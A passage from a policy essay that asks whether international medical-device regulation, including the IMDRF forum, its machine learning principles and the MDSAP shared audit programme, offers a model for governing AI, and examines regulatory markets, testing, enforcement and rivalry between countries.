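Ratification has some value too. Six members that did not write the 2021 principles now report following GMLP: China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland. Three like-minded regulators could not have achieved this by publishing a joint statement on their own websites. It took longer to produce a text that both the US and China accept, but the delay seems reasonable for principles as general as "keep test data separate", which don't go out of date quickly. It is harder to justify for generative AI, where the testing methods are in doubt.

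The FDA raised that doubt in an August 2026 discussion paper. Regulators have usually tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. According to RAPS, the FDA suggested that methods for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI, because the range of possible questions and answers may be too large for any sample to cover. The forum's draft, four months older, recommends stress tests and deliberate attempts to break a model, but still relies heavily on metrics and test data chosen in advance.

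At an industry conference in Boston on 20 October, American and British officials discussed their efforts to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Before the conference, Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, had said of AI in medical devices generally that "close collaboration with the FDA and other regulators will be critical".

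Under a programme announced in June, the two agencies will also each have a liaison officer for the other, and the MHRA is hiring one to work in Washington, according to a UK government release, *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). Both agencies will keep making their own decisions. The British government has accepted all 44 recommendations of the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), so the MHRA will be changing its rules while it works with the FDA. If generative AI follows the same path as GMLP, the two agencies will agree on an approach first, and the forum will take it up some years later.

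## The case for copying the forum in AI regulation, 2019 to 2026

Most people who bring up the forum in discussions of AI, including Ong and colleagues, are interested in medical software. They want countries to agree on issues such as clinical evidence and data security. Their argument doesn't imply that anyone should regulate general chatbots or military drones the same way.

Very few people make the wider claim. Only two works make the case in detail: Clark and Hadfield's paper on regulatory markets and Greenspon's *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (2020). They aren't independent, because Greenspon wrote for the University of Toronto institute where Hadfield worked and took the description of the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) from Clark and Hadfield. Both works also focus more on that programme than on the forum's documents.

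The idea doesn't seem to have caught on since. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collects case studies of international bodies that might hold lessons for AI. These bodies work in civil aviation, nuclear energy, particle physics, climate science and finance, and the forum is not among them.

### From one set of rules to one audit

Clark and Hadfield start from the worry that governments can't keep up with AI companies. Alphabet alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the main American agency for funding computer science had about $6 billion for all fields. AI companies also work across borders, and regulators mostly don't. The history of medical devices suggested a way around both problems:

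1. The GHTF tried to make its members' rules uniform and failed.
2. The forum aimed lower, at technical matters and procedures that needed no new legislation.
3. MDSAP then let a private auditor check one manufacturer for several countries at once, even where their requirements differed.
4. Governments could concentrate on supervising the auditors.
5. A similar market could supply oversight of AI to countries that disagree about the rules.

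The second step achieved less than this account suggests, since some members still apply the forum's documents only in part. The third step was the real innovation because it requires little agreement among regulators. Each can keep all its own requirements, provided it trusts someone else to check that they are met.

### How the audit works, and who pays

Suppose a company makes infusion pumps and sells them in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, the five participating countries that Clark and Hadfield list. It hires a private auditing organization that the programme recognizes. The auditor follows the regulators' protocol and examines the company's quality management, meaning its procedures for designing, making and tracking its products. Much of the audit is based on one international standard, ISO 13485, which several of the countries have adopted. The auditor also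 checks each country's additional requirements, and all five regulators accept the report.

The regulators audit the auditors, partly by watching them at work. Manufacturers pay the auditors, who compete for their business. Clark and Hadfield could not confirm whether the auditors' fees or the participating governments fund this supervision.

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) ran a pilot in 2014 and 2015 and became fully operational in 2017. It had 222 participating manufacturers in January 2017 and 2,711 by August 2018, served by 14 auditing organizations with full or probationary recognition. Many companies presumably joined to keep their Canadian sales, because Health Canada had told manufacturers that from January 2019 it would accept only MDSAP certificates for all but the lowest-risk devices. The figures are therefore weak evidence that companies will volunteer for a shared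 audit, and better evidence that one government can fill such a scheme by making it compulsory.

The audit covers a company's procedures. An auditor might find that the maker of a skin cancer program tests its software carefully and follows up complaints, but that wouldn't establish that the program can recognize a melanoma. Each country would still decide for itself whether to allow the program on the market. The closest equivalent in AI, an audit of how a developer runs its safety tests, would be useful, but a well-run developer can still build a dangerous model.

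### Whether the auditors would stay honest

Clark and Hadfield compare MDSAP with two arrangements that failed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators relied on private agencies' credit ratings without properly supervising the agencies, which gave top grades to mortgage securities that soon collapsed. The US aviation regulator left much of the safety checking of Boeing's aircraft to staff managed by Boeing, and two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. MDSAP's auditors, by contrast, are separate from the manufacturers, and governments check their work.

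Clark and Hadfield also expect less regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They argue that an auditor might win over one government but is unlikely to win over five or six.

This is reasonable, but the more obvious danger is that the manufacturer captures the auditor, because the manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, just as bond issuers chose and paid the rating agencies. An example from device regulation is the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse while the company was filling breast implants with industrial silicone and hiding it from the auditors.

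Several governments read each report, so there are more chances for someone to notice a bad audit. But each government is also more tempted to assume that another is checking, and Clark and Hadfield list this free-riding among the risks of their own proposal. They wrote that it was "too early to assess the efficacy" of MDSAP. The number of manufacturers taking part doesn't show whether the audits find more faults or make patients safer.

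Independence could be harder to secure in AI, where much of the expertise sits inside the companies. Clark and Hadfield, who both had positions at OpenAI when they wrote, imagined the company's safety and policy team leaving to become a private regulator. Such a team would know what to look for, but it might have to inspect the work of former colleagues.

### What a regulatory market would add

MDSAP is only part of what Clark and Hadfield want. In the regulatory market they propose, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, and each works out its own way to achieve that outcome. Every car company must buy oversight from one of them but may switch to another. The private regulators can demand data, order changes or impose fines, and the government suspends or revokes the licence of any that misses the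 target.

MDSAP shows that governments can share private inspectors. It doesn't test the more ambitious idea that private companies competing for customers will invent better regulation than governments do, because its auditors have a much smaller job. The governments write the standards, sometimes in great detail, and the auditors check whether companies meet them.

Clark and Hadfield use commercial drones as their worked example. Tiny, deliberate changes to a picture can make an image-recognition model mistake a panda for a gibbon. A government might set a limit on how often such attacks can succeed against drones in use. Private regulators would then compete to develop defences and tests, and might keep a secret set of attacks to try on their clients' models.

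The example works well because people can count successful attacks. Setting an outcome for a disaster that has never happened would be much harder, since a government couldn't wait to measure the failure rate before deciding whose licence to revoke.

Competition between regulators also requires enough companies to regulate. In August 2018 MDSAP had about 190 manufacturers for each auditing organization. Few companies train the most advanced AI models, and Clark and Hadfield accept that competition is difficult to sustain when only two or three companies develop a given type of AI. Even a large market may not produce competition. Clark and Hadfield describe legal services in England and Wales, where nine approved regulators oversee lawyers but hardly compete, because a solicitor would need to retrain to move to the barristers' regulator. The proposal looks more promising for the many companies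 that sell AI products to banks or hospitals than for the handful of leading developers.

Hadfield and Clark restated the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would still decide what regulation should achieve, and companies would still have to buy oversight from private regulators.

### Deep commitments or many members

Greenspon compares MDSAP with ten other arrangements, including the Outer Space Treaty and the World Trade Organization (WTO), and argues that an institution usually has to choose between demanding a lot of its members and having many of them. The Maritime Labour Convention, for example, covers more than 90 percent of the world's shipping but sets only minimum working conditions, which critics call lax. Greenspon puts MDSAP among the arrangements that favour compliance over wide membership.

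The forum and its audit programme, MDSAP, illustrate this choice. China and Russia help approve the forum's documents, which no member has to implement. Clark and Hadfield name five countries whose regulators accept MDSAP reports, and neither China nor Russia is among them.

Greenspon favours a tiered arrangement for AI, in which many countries would accept some minimum standards and smaller groups would go further, as groups of WTO members do when they sign closer trade agreements. Countries could do this without first settling their deeper disagreements about AI. But Greenspon admits to drawing mostly on successes, which makes cooperation look easier than it is. The exception is cryptography, which governments treated as a matter of national security. They agreed on little beyond a set of general principles, and the market split into incompatible systems.

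### Testing something with no fixed purpose

Device testing, like the forum's risk categories, is hard to apply to general-purpose models because testers need to know at each stage what a device is supposed to do. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Aboy and Minssen describe how manufacturers establish a baseline of safety and effectiveness before sale through bench tests, performance standards and clinical studies, then keep checking with data from real patients.

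In a July 2025 episode of Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, company researcher Chad Atalla says that a system that reports the colour of a traffic light in a photograph is fairly easy to test. General-purpose models are harder to test because "we don't know exactly what task they're supposed to be carrying out." Even a claim that a model reasons well can mean different things to different testers.

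Atalla suggests testing the underlying model, then testing again when a company builds it into a specific product, such as an assistant for writing emails. Device regulation has a good deal to offer at the second stage, where there is a task and a known group of users, but less at the first, where some serious risks appear. A model that could help someone make a chemical weapon is dangerous whether or not any product uses it for chemistry.

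Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws a similar lesson from eight fields. It groups medical devices with aviation and nuclear energy, where strict tests before use give strong assurance but adapt slowly. It suggests that genome editing and nanoscience offer more insight into general-purpose technology because their risks vary so much with the application. Microsoft has an interest in flexible rules because it would have to comply with them. But the forum's own record also supports the point about slowness, since it took years to adopt principles for machine learning that three of its members had already agreed.

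Minssen, a law professor interviewed on the same podcast, is less willing to give up strict testing. Trials of high-risk devices can take years and cost millions of dollars, which keeps out small companies, but Minssen thinks this burden is appropriate for implants and devices that keep people alive. For AI devices that change after approval, Minssen wants continuous testing, which could lower a product's risk category as well as raise it. Continuous testing seems to be the most useful lesson for AI in general, since developers also update chatbots after release, but it requires a regulator with enough money and staff to keep monitoring products.

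### What one audit costs

Ramaley criticizes MDSAP for its cost and complexity. This is a problem for the program's supporters, because small manufacturers were supposed to gain from having fewer separate demands to meet. A company that sells in all five countries can replace several audits with one, but a company that sells only in Canada saves nothing from an audit designed around an international scheme.

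The objection has less force for the largest AI developers, which sell almost everywhere and could easily afford an auditor. It would apply to a small company that adapts someone else's model for one local market. An AI scheme could exempt such companies or give them a simpler audit, although each exception would make the scheme slightly less uniform.

### When a country gains by staying out

A country that ignores an IMDRF document on software mostly creates problems for its own patients and for companies that want to sell there. With advanced AI, a country might attract developers by keeping its rules weak, while people elsewhere bear part of the risk. In its April 2026 draft on AI in medical devices, IMDRF tells countries that they may apply "some or all" of the concepts. Voluntary guidance of this kind works for sharing good practice, but it gives a country that benefits from weak rules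 no reason to strengthen them.

Other countries can respond by controlling access to their markets. Greenspon explains that countries that have ratified the Maritime Labour Convention enforce its standards on every ship that enters their ports, including ships from countries that never signed it. Canada used its market similarly when it required MDSAP certificates. A group of large economies could likewise refuse AI products that lack a recognized audit.

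But AI is harder to stop at a port. Greenspon notes that a company in a strict country could quietly buy AI services from a lax one, and nobody could easily tell where the product came from. Controlling market access also gives regulators no leverage over a model that a developer uses only internally or that criminals run from abroad.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organization that would set international safety standards, help countries implement them and possibly monitor compliance. The forum sets such standards for medical devices and does some of the work of helping countries implement them. It has no inspectors to check what governments report about themselves, and MDSAP's inspectors check only companies.

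Microsoft distinguishes between helping national rules work together and managing risks that threaten everyone, such as AI that speeds up the development of biological weapons. The forum is a reasonable precedent for the first. The nuclear inspectorate is a closer precedent for the second, although it grew out of treaties, and AI has no equivalent ones.

### Rivals at the same table

Greenspon notes that device safety is rarely a matter of national security. Governments can therefore comfortably accept an outside auditor's report. AI, however, has uses in weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks. An auditor of a leading developer would learn its models' weaknesses and might need access to the models themselves. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China admitting an auditor who also answers to the other.

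Rival countries can still reach some kinds of agreement. The United States and China both report following the forum's machine learning principles. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of space, even though this was a security matter. But only governments could reach space at the time, so the treaty had very few parties to restrain. AI rivals could probably agree on definitions or a common format for reporting accidents. Shared inspections, the part of the device system that Clark and Hadfield most want to copy, would be much harder.

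### Having something to converge

When the forum was founded, its members already had agencies that could keep a product off the market, and their systems had a lot in common. Aboy and Minssen observe that most developed countries follow the American or European approach to regulating devices. An MDSAP auditor can work from a list of what each country requires because those requirements exist in law.

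A regulator's power to block a product also improves the evidence. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, speaking about medicines on Microsoft's podcast, calls the FDA a "veto player" and argues that companies would run fewer rigorous trials without it. AI audits would likewise be less rigorous if no regulator could act on a bad report.

The largest jurisdictions differ widely on this. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). An auditor could at least begin to list what Europe requires.

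Doing the same for the United States would be difficult. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The government can stop a release, but companies can't easily tell what they must do to avoid that, and foreign regulators have no published standard to compare with their own.

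On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

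This reverses the order in which device regulation developed, but the forum's history offers Britain some encouragement. Its members agreed on a definition of medical software before the EU adopted its current classification rule, so countries can settle terms before they finish their laws. That precedent does not extend to the "independent checks" in the Compact. Someone would have to decide who may carry them out, what they must examine and what happens to a developer that fails. In the device system, national regulators had the legal authority to decide this before they agreed to share an auditor.
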